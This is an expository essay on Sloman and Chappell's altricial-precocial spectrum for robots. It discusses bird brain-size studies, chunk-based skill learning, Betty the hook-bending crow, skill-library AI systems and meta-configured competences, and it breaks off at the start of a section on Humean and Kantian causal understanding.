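# Aaron Sloman and Jackie Chappell on Innate and Developed Skills in Animals and Robots

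## The spectrum from ready-made to developed skills

The altricial-precocial spectrum for robots is a proposal about how to divide a machine's abilities between those its designers build in and those it develops for itself. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, and Jackie Chappell, a biologist who studies animal cognition, put it forward at the University of Birmingham in 2005. They borrowed the two terms from zoology. Precocial animals are born or hatched well developed and can do a lot almost immediately. A chick pecks for food, and a newborn deer can find a nipple and run with the herd within hours. Altricial animals, such as humans and crows, start out helpless and depend on their parents. Yet some altricial animals become far more flexible adults than any deer, and Sloman and Chappell thought robot builders should want to know how.

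Sloman approached the question through the design of whole minds. According to the University of Birmingham, he retired in 2002 and continued full-time research. In *Grand Challenge 5*, a British research proposal he moderated around 2004, he set the goal of combining low-level brain processes and high-level thinking in one working robot. Chappell contributed expertise on animals. She had studied New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools, and was one of the three researchers who reported in 2002 that a crow called Betty made hooks out of wire. The two worked with colleagues on CoSy, an EU-funded robotics project. *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) describes one of its test cases, a robot that sees, handles and talks about objects on a tabletop.

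The joint work began when Sloman and Chappell presented *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2005. That summer they wrote a shorter version for the newsletter AISB Quarterly. The CoSy paper followed in 2006. Chappell and Sloman's *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* (2007) proposed an architecture that grows itself. *How to build an information gathering and processing system*, by Chappell, Demery and colleagues (2012), compared a hypothetical Mars rover with a New Caledonian crow. Sloman's sequel, *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness* (2020), extended the ideas to the study of consciousness.

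### The machine that starts with nothing

In their 2005 paper, Sloman and Chappell responded to two objections that they had seen designers of intelligent systems meet repeatedly. The first is that the task is impossibly difficult for any non-trivial system. The second is that a designed system wouldn't be intelligent even if it worked, because everything it did would result from its designer's decisions. Anyone who accepts these objections may well conclude that a machine should start without any knowledge and learn what it needs by interacting with the world, perhaps with a teacher's help.

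Such a machine is a general-purpose learner, with almost no knowledge at the start and one broad method for getting more. Sloman and Chappell chiefly had in mind reinforcement learning, in which rewards and punishments gradually change behaviour. The machine would have some built-in drives and aversions, and its responses would develop over many encounters. They cited several similar projects, including Steve Grand's android Lucy and the developmental robots of the computer scientist Juyang Weng.

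They replied with examples from animals. The deer can run without having had time to learn how by reward and punishment. Animals also learn some things more easily than others. Sloman and Chappell cite a 1972 experiment in which Domjan and Wilson found that rats readily learned to connect the taste of water with sickness, and a ringing bell with electric shock, but could not learn to connect noise with sickness or taste with shock. Natural selection had apparently shaped what the rats could learn as well as what they could do.

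This deals with the second objection better than the first. Nobody calls a crow unintelligent because its genome supplied some of its abilities. But the difficulty of design remains, and Sloman and Chappell more or less granted it. They wrote in AISB Quarterly that nobody knew how to design a robot with the abilities of a newborn deer. They added, long before today's language models, that no known learning mechanism could turn a helpless, infant-like robot into a talkative child in whatever country it was in.

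### From kinds of animal to kinds of skill

Biologists apply the labels "precocial" and "altricial" to species. Sloman and Chappell also applied them to single skills, and most of their argument depends on this use. A precocial skill develops mainly under genetic control and takes much the same form in different environments, though experience may fine-tune it. An altricial skill develops through the individual's exploration and learning, and can vary widely within a species, as languages do among people.

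One animal can have both ready-made and developed skills. Human babies are helpless but can suck, and nestlings beg for food without being taught. A precocial skill doesn't have to be present at birth. Some birds that hatch naked and blind fly at the first attempt weeks later, and some inherit the skills they need for migration. In the 2006 paper, Sloman and colleagues therefore preferred to contrast competences rather than species.

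The 2005 paper's general claim, Conjecture 1, is that there is "a spectrum of capabilities, with many discontinuities", rather than a sharp division between altricial and precocial species or a continuum of cases. According to the conjecture, each species has its own unique collection of skills from different parts of the spectrum. The paper also suggests that engineers may find a similar variety of designs useful in robots.

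Sloman and Chappell denied that the spectrum is a continuum. They believed that tuning an existing skill and constructing a new one require different machinery, so no amount of tuning would produce a new skill. They thought new skills come from play and exploration, which yield reusable pieces of knowledge.

### What favours each kind

Sloman and Chappell list several reasons why a skill might come ready-made in one animal and develop through learning in another. The first is opportunity. A young blackcap, a small songbird, makes its first migration alone, so it has no adult to follow and no chance to practise the route. Birds of other species raise the brown-headed cowbird, so it can hardly learn from them the call that serves as a "password" for recognising other cowbirds, and must have the call already.

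Risk also matters, because learning from mistakes is not much use to an animal that is likely to die from one before it can breed. Newly hatched Atlantic salmon recognise predators. Birds that nest on cliffs have to fly properly when they first leave the ledge, even though they belong to altricial species and their parents have fed them until then. Wildebeest calves have little time to learn, because they must keep up with the herd soon after birth.

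Sloman and Chappell ask why animals don't all start with everything they need, given how much the genome can supply. Part of their answer is that inheritance works only for what stays the same. Unlike fleeing prey, grass behaves predictably, which may be why grazing animals have many precocial skills while hunting mammals and birds tend to develop slowly. When an animal meets conditions that none of its ancestors met, natural selection has had no chance to adapt the species to them, so only the individual can adapt. Sometimes adjusting an old skill is enough. But against opponents who keep inventing weapons, or new defences against the old ones, the individual needs new concepts and new kinds of behaviour.

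They also suggest that the genome may lack room for everything a sophisticated adult must know. And a skill fixed early could hinder later learning by supplying the wrong building blocks.

Developing skills after birth also has drawbacks. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and the human brain takes about 20 per cent of what the body uses at rest. Learning is slow and can be dangerous. Parents who guard and feed their young give up food, expose themselves to predators and breed less often. Sloman and Chappell note in a footnote that precocial young also make demands on their parents, who may have to put more resources into them before birth, and this point has turned out to be more important than its placement suggests.

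### A flight controller and a carer

The two robots in the paper are near opposite ends of the spectrum. A flight controller has a fairly static task, has to work quickly, and could cause a disaster by making mistakes while learning. Sloman and Chappell conclude that it needs precocial skills, with some capacity for adaptation and self-calibration. A robot that looks after elderly people faces tasks that vary widely and change in complicated ways. It should cope without going back to the factory for reprogramming, so they assign it altricial abilities.

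Many of the robot carer's skills, though, should be ready-made, like the flight controller's. A robot helping someone out of the bath can't learn by trial and error how tightly it may grip an arm, or what happens if it lets go. It also has to be of some use in its first week. It should therefore start with safe limits on force, reliable balance and the ability to notice that a person has fallen. It can learn the layout of the flat and the owner's daily routine later.

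In the 2012 paper, Chappell and colleagues make the same point about the Mars rover, which has to explore and can't have a prepared response to everything. They argue that it might still need a built-in ability to grasp a rock and to stay within its safe load. Otherwise it could damage itself beyond repair or never start collecting. They compare it to the New Caledonian crow, which can take several years to reach adult skill with tools, although juveniles already handle objects in stereotyped ways that look like precursors of adult tool use.

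Every crow has to learn for itself, whereas a company can train one robot and copy what it learned into thousands of others. The copies then have the skill ready-made, although no engineer wrote it. So the argument for a long, protected childhood applies to robots only where a lesson from one home fails in the next, which might happen quite often for a robot carer.

### Do helpless young become clever adults?

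Sloman and Chappell became interested in altricial animals, which are born helpless, because they include humans, other primates, hunting mammals and nest-building birds. They wisely claimed only that helpless young "sometimes" become the more impressive adults. Elephant calves stand and walk soon after birth, and dolphin calves swim at once, yet few people would call the adults of either species simple. Octopus hatchlings get no parental care, but Sloman later used an octopus that carries a discarded shell as a portable shelter as one of his examples of intelligent behaviour.

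Individual cases can mislead in either direction, so comparative studies are useful. These mostly use brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in for cognitive ability, and most of the evidence concerns birds. Bennett and Harvey (1985) and Iwaniuk and Nelson (2003) found that precocial birds tend to have small brains for their bodies and altricial birds large ones. Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Social bonds in birds are associated with brain size*, describe both associations as strong.

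The strength of the link depends on what else the analysis includes. Hardie and Cooney (2022) examined 1,886 species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*. They scored each species on a continuous scale from altricial to precocial, based on measurements of its young, whereas earlier researchers had sorted birds into a few categories. They also allowed for shared ancestry, diet, foraging, migration and social life. Highly precocial species still had smaller brains, and leaving out development worsened the statistical model more than leaving out any other factor. But development added only about 1 per cent to the variation the model explained. The factors that mattered also differed among the 13 groups of birds they analysed separately, and in three groups (ducks and geese, hawks and eagles, and honeyeaters and their relatives) they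 detected no effect of anything they had measured.

In a second large study, Michael Griesser, Carel van Schaik and their colleagues compared how much energy parents put into their offspring across 1,176 bird species. The longer parents fed their young, the larger the adult brain tended to be (Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, *Clever birds need caring parents*, 2023). In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), a review of this and related research, van Schaik, Song and colleagues report that the usual links between brain size and group size, social bonds or ecological niche practically disappeared once the team had taken parental provisioning into account. The exceptions were habits that directly affect an animal's energy budget, such as long-distance migration.

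Their explanation is about energy. A growing brain uses a lot of energy before it can help the animal find food. Parents can supply that energy, and altricial birds supply all of it, because the chick's brain finishes growing by the time it leaves the nest. On this account, helplessness is mostly a sign that another animal is supplying the energy. A precocial chick gets what is in the egg and then has to feed itself while its brain is still growing.

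But parents can also invest earlier. Parrots do both. Stanford University's *Precocial and Altricial* describes them as altricial birds that lay nutrient-rich eggs like those of precocial species, and they are among the most intelligent birds. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, tested the wider pattern on more than 2,500 vertebrate species. Among birds, mammals and the group that contains sharks and rays, species with larger newborns had larger adult brains, after correction for adult body size. They found no such overall relation in amphibians, reptiles or ray-finned fishes. They measured the size of newborns, not their competence, and a large newborn can be helpless, as human babies are. Still, the result makes elephants and dolphins much less puzzling, because their mothers invest heavily before birth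 and then provide milk for a long time. The octopus remains puzzling, since all these studies are of vertebrates.

None of this shows that altricial animals learn in a special way, which is what Sloman and Chappell most wanted to establish. They suggested, calling the idea "very vague" themselves, that infants start physically immature so that early learning can be built into the brain while it grows. The bird evidence seems hard to reconcile with that, because if an altricial chick's brain is full size when it leaves the nest, much of its practice at finding food comes after the brain has stopped growing. Connections in the brain may go on changing, however. Slow development might also produce clever adults in another way. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, point to models in which a longer late stage of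 development in altricial young lets more neurons accumulate in the pallium, a part of the forebrain. More neurons might help any kind of learner, including a general-purpose one.

### How much Conjecture 1 rules out

Elephants and octopuses are consistent with Conjecture 1, which allows each species its own mixture of ready-made and developed skills. Even an animal that walks on its first day and goes on learning for decades fits. This may suit engineers, since it discourages them from sorting robots into two categories. It is less satisfactory as a claim about nature, because it's hard to think of an animal that would contradict it. The claim about discontinuities has the most content, but the 2005 paper supplies no scale on which a gap would show up. The continuous score that Hardie and Cooney used doesn't help, because it describes the development of chicks, which could vary smoothly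 even if there were sharp breaks between kinds of skill.

The trade-off factors are easier to test, because they help predict which skills should come ready-made. If risk matters in the way Sloman and Chappell think, chicks of cliff-nesting species should need less practice at flying than chicks of close relatives that nest near the ground.

Predicting whether a skill will be inherited or learned is harder when two factors favour different outcomes. Failing to recognise a predator can be fatal, which favours inherited recognition, as in the salmon. But new predators arrive and old ones change their habits, which favours learning. Sloman and Chappell don't say how to weigh the two. A biologist could therefore explain either result afterwards, by citing risk if recognition is inherited or unpredictability if it is learned. The result counts as a test only if the biologist has said beforehand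 which factor should matter more.

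## How exploration could build reusable skills

Conjectures 2 to 5 of Sloman and Chappell's 2005 paper can be read together as one suggested mechanism for how an animal builds its own skills. A young animal experiments without any particular aim, keeps the results that meet some very general criteria, and combines them into larger skills. Sloman and Chappell thought this might explain how people, apes and some members of the crow family can suddenly solve a hard problem by putting together pieces they already have.

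### Building skills through play

According to Conjecture 2, evolution gives such an animal abstract knowledge of how physically possible environments can differ, and ways to find out which possibilities hold where it lives. The AISB Quarterly article suggests more specifically that the animal might inherit concepts of space and time, which help it pick out patterns in what it perceives, and a concept of causation, which helps it pick out patterns in its actions. It might also inherit some knowledge of how to check whether one event causes another or merely accompanies it.

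According to Conjecture 3, which concerns motivation, the animal experiments constantly, often when it has no food, escape or mate to gain. Sloman and Chappell cite a video of an eleven-month-old child exploring what yogurt will do. The animal collects chunks from this kind of play. Chunks are reusable pieces of information about what it can do and what can happen, with their preconditions and effects. For example, a chunk for lifting a cup might have the precondition that the cup is within reach and the effect that the cup is in the hand. The animal can also get some chunks just by watching, because it can sort what it perceives into recurring kinds without touching anything.

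Most of what happens in play isn't worth remembering, so the animal has to be selective. Sloman and Chappell propose that it keeps what is "interesting", and in the conference paper they mention symmetry, elegance and power. By power they mean getting a big effect from little effort, or making something work that had failed before. Their list in AISB Quarterly keeps symmetry and complex effects from simple actions, but drops elegance and adds frequency. Frequent occurrence and first-time success are nearly opposite reasons for storing something, and Sloman and Chappell don't explain how to weigh them.

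Under Conjecture 4, some altricial species also combine chunks into larger ones. An animal that can pick something up and can move something to its mouth may join the two actions into a single unit, and can then bring any small object to its mouth. Repeatedly moving right and left is another useful unit, because the changing view provides information about three-dimensional structure. The animal can combine chunks using sequences, loops and conditional tests, which make its next action depend on what it finds. It stores interesting results, which can become parts of still larger chunks. Sloman and Chappell argued that mechanisms that gradually change weights or probabilities aren't enough for this, because the animal must be able to refer to each chunk separately to combine two and immediately do something new.

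Conjecture 5 extends this to mental actions, such as forming a goal, solving a problem or forming a concept. An animal with this ability might store a good way of breaking up a problem just as it stores a good way of gripping a stick. If it could treat its methods of combining skills the same way, its learning would change how it learns later.

The same inherited mechanism could produce very different adults, depending on their bodies and surroundings. A hand with five jointed fingers allows far more combinations of movements than a beak does, and it can also move independently of the eyes. Sloman and Chappell compare children who play with sand, sticks and mud with children who play with stacking cups, Lego and computers, and expect the two groups to develop different concepts as well as different habits.

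Sloman and Chappell admitted that they had "said very little about how [the mechanisms] might work". They don't say how a brain or a computer would measure elegance, where one chunk should end and the next begin, or whether the animal ever discards a chunk. It is also unclear how much the mechanism depends on reward. If an animal repeats and remembers whatever interests it, interest has much the same role as reward in reinforcement learning, except that it comes from inside the animal. The mechanism differs more clearly from gradual learning in that it stores and combines separate chunks.

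### A program that learns to count

Sloman and Chappell did have a small demonstration of that part. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine learning, explained the idea to Sloman in 1981, and it became a teaching program in Poplog, a programming system used in AI. The world in *TEACH FINGER* (1983) consists of a row of blocks, a "finger" that points at one of them, and a counter that runs from 0 to 20. The program starts with four actions, which move the finger one place left or right and raise or lower the counter by one. It can also repeat an action until that action becomes impossible.

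The user sets a goal, such as having the finger on block 5 and the counter at 5. The program tries single actions, then pairs, then groups of three, and by default stops after 120 attempts. When a plan works, the program adds it to its list of actions and can use or repeat it in later plans.

The user's main task is to teach the program to count the blocks from any starting position, and two lessons can be enough. In one, the program learns to move the finger to the far left and bring the counter to zero. In the other, it learns to move one block to the right and then add one. It can then count with a two-part plan, running the first stored plan and repeating the second until it runs out of blocks. Without stored plans or repetition, there would be too many sequences to search practically. In Poplog's example, the finger starts on block 3 of seven and the counter at 17. The shortest route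 to block 7 with the counter at 7 takes 14 single steps, and there are about 268 million sequences of that length.

According to Poplog, the program sometimes reaches a goal "by accident", with a plan that won't work in other circumstances. Suppose in the second lesson it learned to add one first and then move right. The user would be just as satisfied at the time. But when the program repeated the plan, it would add an extra one at the last block before failing to move right, and the count would be wrong.

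Sloman and Chappell used the program to show how a few stored chunks can suddenly bring a difficult problem within reach. But its learning involves no play. A person chooses every goal, in an order that leads towards counting, so the program needs no criteria for what is interesting. It stores a plan simply because the plan reached the goal.

### When stored skills get in the way

An invented example, not taken from Sloman and Chappell, shows how much the teacher's choices can reduce the search. Suppose a robot has 4 basic actions and faces a problem that takes 12 of them in the right order. There are 4^12 = 16,777,216 sequences of that length. If the solution consists of three 4-step chunks that the robot already knows, it only has to make 3 choices from 7 units (the 4 actions and the 3 chunks), which leaves 7^3 = 343 possibilities. Finding the chunks in the first place took at most 3 ×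 256 = 768 trials, because there are only 4^4 = 256 sequences of four steps.

These figures assume that the robot recognised each useful chunk when it came across it. If its criteria were too generous, it might have stored 97 useless chunks as well. With 104 units, it would have 104^3 = 1,124,864 possibilities instead of 343. That is still fewer than the 4^12 it would have without chunks, but the advantage shrinks as the collection grows and disappears at 256 units, because 256^3 equals 4^12.

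Selfridge's program would run into this difficulty almost immediately. Its four actions and their repeated forms make 8 elements, which give 72 plans of one or two elements, so it can try them all within its limit of 120 attempts. Once it has stored two plans, it has 12 elements and 156 such plans, which is more than it can try.

Researchers who worked on earlier chunk-learning programs called this the utility problem. In the 1980s Steven Minton found that a planning program could become slower as it learned, because checking whether its stored rules applied could take more time than the rules saved. He therefore judged a rule by the time it saved multiplied by how often it applied, minus the time spent checking it. Soar, a problem-solving system that Sloman and Chappell mention as a comparison, turns the solution of a subproblem into a new rule, which its designers also call a chunk. Milind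 Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that some of these chunks took so long to check that they slowed Soar down. The difficulty in the robot example comes from extra choices rather than from checking rules, but in both cases learning something true can make a system worse at solving problems.

In AISB Quarterly, Sloman and Chappell proposed that the animal index its chunks by their preconditions and effects. This partly answers the search problem, although they didn't present it as an answer. If an index let the robot consider just 10 of its 104 units at each step, it would have only 1,000 three-step sequences to try. This works if the right chunk is among the ten, so the difficulty becomes indexing the chunks well.

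Forgetting is another possible answer. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, note that 20 elements can form more than a million combinations, even if order doesn't matter. In their model, the weight of a memory rises each time the animal meets the pattern and decays in between. The memory becomes permanent only if its weight reaches a threshold, so most accidental combinations fade. In their example, each encounter adds 1, each minute takes away 0.1 and the threshold is 4. An animal that meets the pattern every five minutes will remember it permanently within 30 to 40 minutes, but one that meets it once an hour never will.

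They also point out that a large chunk can make an animal less flexible. Suppose it has found food by going from A to B to C, and on other occasions from X to B to Z. If there is no food at C, it can go back to B and try Z, but not if it has stored each route as one indivisible unit. Forming chunks too quickly can also mislead an animal. Cleaner fish, for example, do best to serve visiting fish before residents, since visitors may leave if they have to wait. Occasionally a second visitor arrives after the first has left, and the cleaner may learn from this that serving residents first is just as good.

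Given this model, Sloman and Chappell's objection to gradually changing weights seems too strong. Its weights change gradually, yet they produce separate chunks that the animal can combine into a sequence it has never tried. Gradual learning might be how chunks form, even if combining them takes something more. But because the model relies mainly on frequency, it would lose the rare success that Sloman and Chappell also wanted the animal to keep, unless a high reward or danger gave the memory extra weight, as Lotem and Halpern allow.

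### Did Betty invent her hook?

Sloman and Chappell suggested that reusing chunks in new combinations might explain how New Caledonian crows solve problems creatively. The best-known case was Betty, a crow that made hooks out of wire. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik gave Betty and a male crow a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one, with food in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

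The researchers then left a single straight wire on top of the tube. They counted ten valid trials, in which a bird got the food, and left out seven in which the wire fell into the tube and couldn't be recovered. Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times. The male got the food once, using the straight wire. Betty usually tried the straight wire first, then wedged one end in sticky tape or held it with her feet and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. As far as the researchers knew, her only similar experience was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. But she had come from the wild as a juvenile, and they knew nothing about her life before that.

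Kenward, Rutz and colleagues (2006), in *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*, avoided that problem by hand-rearing four crows hatched in captivity, one of them Betty's daughter. Two regularly watched a human foster parent use a twig to get meat out of holes, while the other two never saw anyone use a tool. Bluff, Weir and colleagues, in *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows*, report that all four were using sticks to get food by 79 days old, with no obvious difference in when they started. However, the tutored pair spent more time carrying twigs and inserting them.

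The birds' earlier behaviour is more relevant to Conjecture 3. Weeks before any of them got food with a tool, all four held twigs in their beaks and moved them back and forth against a perch or some other surface, with the motion a crow uses to probe a hole. This produced no food, so food can't have rewarded it. It looks like the unrewarded experimentation that Sloman and Chappell had in mind, though the evidence comes from only four birds. But the movements were stereotyped and already suited to using tools. The crows seem to have inherited some of the chunks as well as a drive to practise them, which is a more precocial start than Conjecture 2 suggests.

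Ten years later, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) reported in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* that wild-caught crows bend their tools too. In their experiment, 18 birds in field aviaries made 85 hooked stick tools to get food out of drilled logs. Ten of the birds bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One pushed its tools against hard surfaces, and another wedged them into holes and pulled sideways, much as Betty had done with her wire. The researchers later confirmed that crows also bend tools in the wild.

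These findings weaken the case for creative recombination, because that case depended on the bending being new. Bluff and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they knew of no natural material a crow could bend and use like garden wire. The crows that Rutz and colleagues studied prefer a shrub whose side branches are stiffer and springier than wire but will hold a bend. Betty may have known the technique before she was caught, or inherited a tendency towards it. And if her species already bends a stick and then fishes for food with it, she had the whole sequence as well as the separate actions. Rutz and colleagues add that the vigorous pulling a branch needs would put a pronounced bend in wire, whether or not the bird was trying to make a hook. They suggest that a control task in which the wire didn't need bending would have helped settle this.

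Betty's bending still differed from that of wild crows, which make the hook by shaping the joint where a side branch meets the stem and use bending only to curve the shaft. Betty made the hook itself by bending. Bluff and colleagues describe later tests in which she also adapted to flat aluminium strips, which she couldn't wedge in place as she had the wire. After a few failures she began to bend the end she was holding in her beak, and then turned the strip round to use it. When the researchers gave her a strip bent into a U that was too short to reach the food, she straightened it and got the food on two of the three valid trials, although she had previously got food by bending.

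That is hard to explain as a fixed routine, but it is far from proof that she worked the answer out in advance. In five of the first ten valid trials with the aluminium, she probed with the unbent end while holding the hook in her beak. A few people made the same mistake at a Royal Society exhibition, where the Oxford researchers gave visitors pliers and a piece of wire or aluminium strip. They bent a good hook and then put the straight end into the tube. Children find the problem harder. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook* cites experiments in which children up to the age of five failed to make a hook, and most succeeded only by the age of eight. Five-year-olds have presumably bent and hooked things many times, so having the necessary chunks doesn't mean that a child will combine them.

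### Software that keeps its skills

In software, researchers can inspect the store of skills directly. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solved programming problems supplied by people and then looked for pieces of code that its solutions had in common. It added a piece to its library when doing so made the library and the solutions together more compact. This test is a precise version of elegance, and it limits the utility problem by excluding pieces that don't save more code than they add.

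Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023), went further towards open-ended play. It used a language model to choose its own tasks in the game Minecraft and write programs to carry them out. It stored the programs that worked, retrieved them later by matching descriptions, and built more complicated programs out of simpler ones.

In 2025 Boyuan Zheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to websites in *SkillWeaver*. On an unfamiliar site, their agent proposes skills, practises them and turns successful attempts into short programs it can reuse. On WebArena, a collection of test websites, these programs raised the agent's success rate by a relative 31.8 per cent. Weaker models also did better when they used skills written by a stronger model.

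SkillWeaver comes close to Conjecture 3, since the agent explores before it has a particular job and keeps what it learns in a reusable form. But people tell the agent to explore and give it a programming language that already has sequences, loops and conditionals. The agent also uses a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing to judge which skills are worth practising, so it doesn't have to discover for itself that a search box or a shopping basket is interesting. SkillWeaver mostly doesn't address Conjecture 5, because the stored programs operate websites and don't give the agent new ways of forming goals or concepts.

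## Competences that change how later learning works

Learning to read gives a child new ways to learn. Sloman and Chappell touched on this kind of change in Conjecture 5, and over the next two years they made it central to their theory and introduced new terms for it.

### From "altricial" to "meta-configured"

The old terms had become awkward because they normally describe an animal's condition at birth, while Sloman and Chappell were interested in how its abilities develop afterwards. In *Evolution of two ways of understanding causation* (2007), they thought the two usually went together but didn't have to. They wondered whether elephants were an exception, and allowed that a machine might start out fully formed and fairly competent and still be able to learn new kinds of things.

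Under their new definitions, the genome largely fixes the form of a pre-configured competence. The competence may stay inactive until long after birth, as sexual competences do, and its growth may depend on standard, predictable features of the environment as well as on DNA. A meta-configured competence develops when the animal's existing competences interact with the environment. Meta-competences are competences for acquiring new competences. An animal inherits some and learns others.

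Sloman and Chappell didn't always define "meta-configured" the same way. In 2006, Sloman and colleagues used it for any skill that an innate ability lets an animal acquire by interacting with its surroundings, which covers most learned skills. In 2012, Chappell and colleagues reserved it for competences based on forms of development that earlier learning produced. The narrower sense is more useful, because the wider one means little more than "learned".

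Chappell and Sloman (2007), in *Understanding causation*, also treated meta-configuration as more specific than learning. They described three options for evolution or an engineer: build in almost everything, let the animal learn from scratch with some constraints, or build in a framework and let learning supply the content. The third option is meta-configuration. They said that a species could mix these options. They classed an orangutan's knowledge of where the fruit trees are as learning from scratch, although they still called it an altricial skill.

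### From sounds to reading

Sloman and Chappell drew a diagram of the routes from genome to behaviour. The most direct routes, on the left, go through pre-configured competences. Further right, inherited meta-competences work on what the animal encounters and produce new competences. Some of these are also meta-competences, and they open routes that didn't exist before the earlier learning. The longer the route, the more its results can vary between individuals.

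A child learning to speak and read would use all of these routes. Newborns can cry and hear differences between speech sounds without being taught. Over the first year, the baby adjusts to the language around it. A baby in Tokyo gets worse at telling an English "r" from an "l", while a baby in London gets better. Both presumably inherited the same way of learning, but the results depend on where they live.

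Familiar sounds help the child pick out words. Once it knows some words and roughly how they fit together, it can learn others in a new way, from the sentences they appear in. If it hears "the wug is asleep", it can work out that a wug is probably an animal, without ever having seen one. The child can't have inherited all of this method, because the method depends on knowing some English. The method is a learned meta-competence, and the words the child learns through it are meta-configured in the narrow sense.

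Learning grammar involves a larger change. Chappell and colleagues drew on the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who argued that children first become competent at something and later reorganise what they know into a more general form. A child begins with separate words and phrases and later develops a system that can produce sentences the child has never heard. In *The biological bases of mathematical competences*, Sloman calls such a change a "phase transition", in which a generative system replaces the earlier generalisations. Children's mistakes are some evidence for this change. A child who used to say "went" may start saying "goed", which the child probably didn't copy from an adult.

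Reading depends on all of these stages. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and many societies never used it, so the genome is unlikely to contain a route specifically for reading. A child learns that marks on a page stand for sounds and words it already knows. It can then learn from people it will never meet, and some of what it reads may be about how to learn.

It is less clear that the child needs special inherited machinery for this. A single general-purpose learner might also learn new words faster once it knew some English, without any change to its basic learning rule. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could read the definition of an invented word and then use the word sensibly in a sentence, so one general method can produce a learned meta-competence. But GPT-3 needed far more text than any child hears, and Sloman and Chappell could still argue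 that a child learns from so little because it inherits more.

### Rats and first flights

Domjan and Wilson's rats readily learned to connect sickness with a taste but not with a noise. A rat isn't born avoiding a particular flavour, so the aversion is learned and therefore meta-configured in the wide sense. It is meta-configured in the narrow sense only if the rat's bias towards linking sickness to food came from earlier learning.

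Chappell and Sloman used the study to show the value of sensible defaults. A sick rat has far fewer possible causes to choose from if it considers only what it has eaten, rather than everything it saw and heard that day. The study also suggests that the speed of learning is a poor guide to how a competence developed. A rat can learn to avoid a flavour after being sick once, although Sloman and Chappell contrasted the rapid learning of meta-configured animals with the slow adjustment of probabilities.

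A chick on a cliff ledge first flies weeks after hatching, and a young blackcap first migrates later still. Both skills can be pre-configured under the 2007 definition, because it allows a competence to be inactive for a long time. But in 2012 Chappell and colleagues explained "pre-configured" as "present at birth", which would exclude both skills. The earlier definition is better, although it means a biologist can't classify a skill just by noting when it appears. The biologist has to raise birds without the relevant practice and see whether they can fly anyway.

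### Between many modules and a few learning methods

In *Computational Cognitive Epigenetics* (2007), a commentary on a book about evolution by Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, Sloman and Chappell proposed a position between theories in which an infant has many innate, subject-specific modules and theories in which it has a few general learning methods. The infant would inherit very little information about particular things in the world, but much more about what to try, what to watch for, what to store and how to combine the results.

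The more the infant inherits, the closer this account is to a theory of modules. Chappell and Sloman thought the built-in defaults were "probably very rich". Their suggestions included spatial concepts such as "near" and "on top of", the order of events, and the solidity of objects. These are fairly close to the systems for objects and space that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke attributes to infants. Mareschal, Thomas and Johnson (2025) describe neuroconstructivism, which studies how brain and mind develop together, as another middle ground, and they stress that behaviour and environment affect how genes work.

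Sloman and Chappell also argued that animals, and infants who can't yet talk, need languages inside their heads. A bird repairing a nest has to register which parts are there, what is missing and where the next twig should go, then use this information to choose a twig and push it in so that the others hold it. Sloman infers that the bird's information must have parts that can combine in new ways to represent new situations, and he calls such a system an internal language. No other animal has to understand it. It needn't be a string of words, and some of it might be more like a map or a changing picture.

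The argument is strongest for animals that plan. A nest-building animal might manage with simple rules for responding to the gap in front of it, because the half-built nest stores much of the information. *Portia*, a hunting spider, is a better example. Sloman and colleagues describe how it scans its surroundings, then sometimes takes a roundabout route to a place above its prey, losing sight of the prey on the way. During that time, something inside the spider has to stand for the prey or the route. The researchers say this suggests an internal representation of space but doesn't prove it. Even if they are right, "language" may be too strong a word for that representation.

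If later competences depend on earlier learning, the brain areas that support them might develop late. Sloman and Chappell therefore expected frontal areas, which are important for planning and self-control, to mature after the areas that handle perception. In 2007, John Gilmore and colleagues reported scans of 74 babies in the first few weeks after birth. Grey matter was growing much faster in the occipital regions, at the back of the brain, than in the prefrontal regions. This fits the expectation but supports it only weakly, because a fixed genetic timetable could produce the same order even if frontal development did not depend on earlier learning.

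### Learning about things outside the body

In their 2007 journal paper, Chappell and Sloman proposed an architecture that develops an "exosomatic" ontology, which refers to things outside the body. They contrasted this architecture with systems that learn only sensorimotor contingencies, the regular links between an animal's sensory and motor signals.

A robot with two grippers that learns to grasp a cup from ten viewing positions may have to learn 20 combinations of signals. It could instead represent the grasp as two surfaces closing on opposite sides of an object. This description is the same from every position and for either gripper. The description also applies to a person's hand, even though the robot gets no motor signals from the hand. Sloman and colleagues thought an animal would need this kind of information to recognise what others can do, for example when a parent watches its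 young.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a sensorimotor learner might find an abstract pattern that the 20 combinations share. Properties that an animal can't sense directly are harder for such a learner. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), Sloman suggests that a learner who finds unexplained differences in how things behave might suppose that the things are made of different materials. He said he knew of no AI work that had modelled this process of forming a new theory and new concepts together.

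### Two ways of understanding causes

Sloman and Chappell distinguished two kinds of causal understanding, which they named after the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. An animal with Humean understanding has learned from correlation that one event usually follows another, perhaps with an estimate of how likely it is. An animal with Kantian understanding can work out what must happen from the structure of a situation, including the shapes, positions and materials of the things involved.

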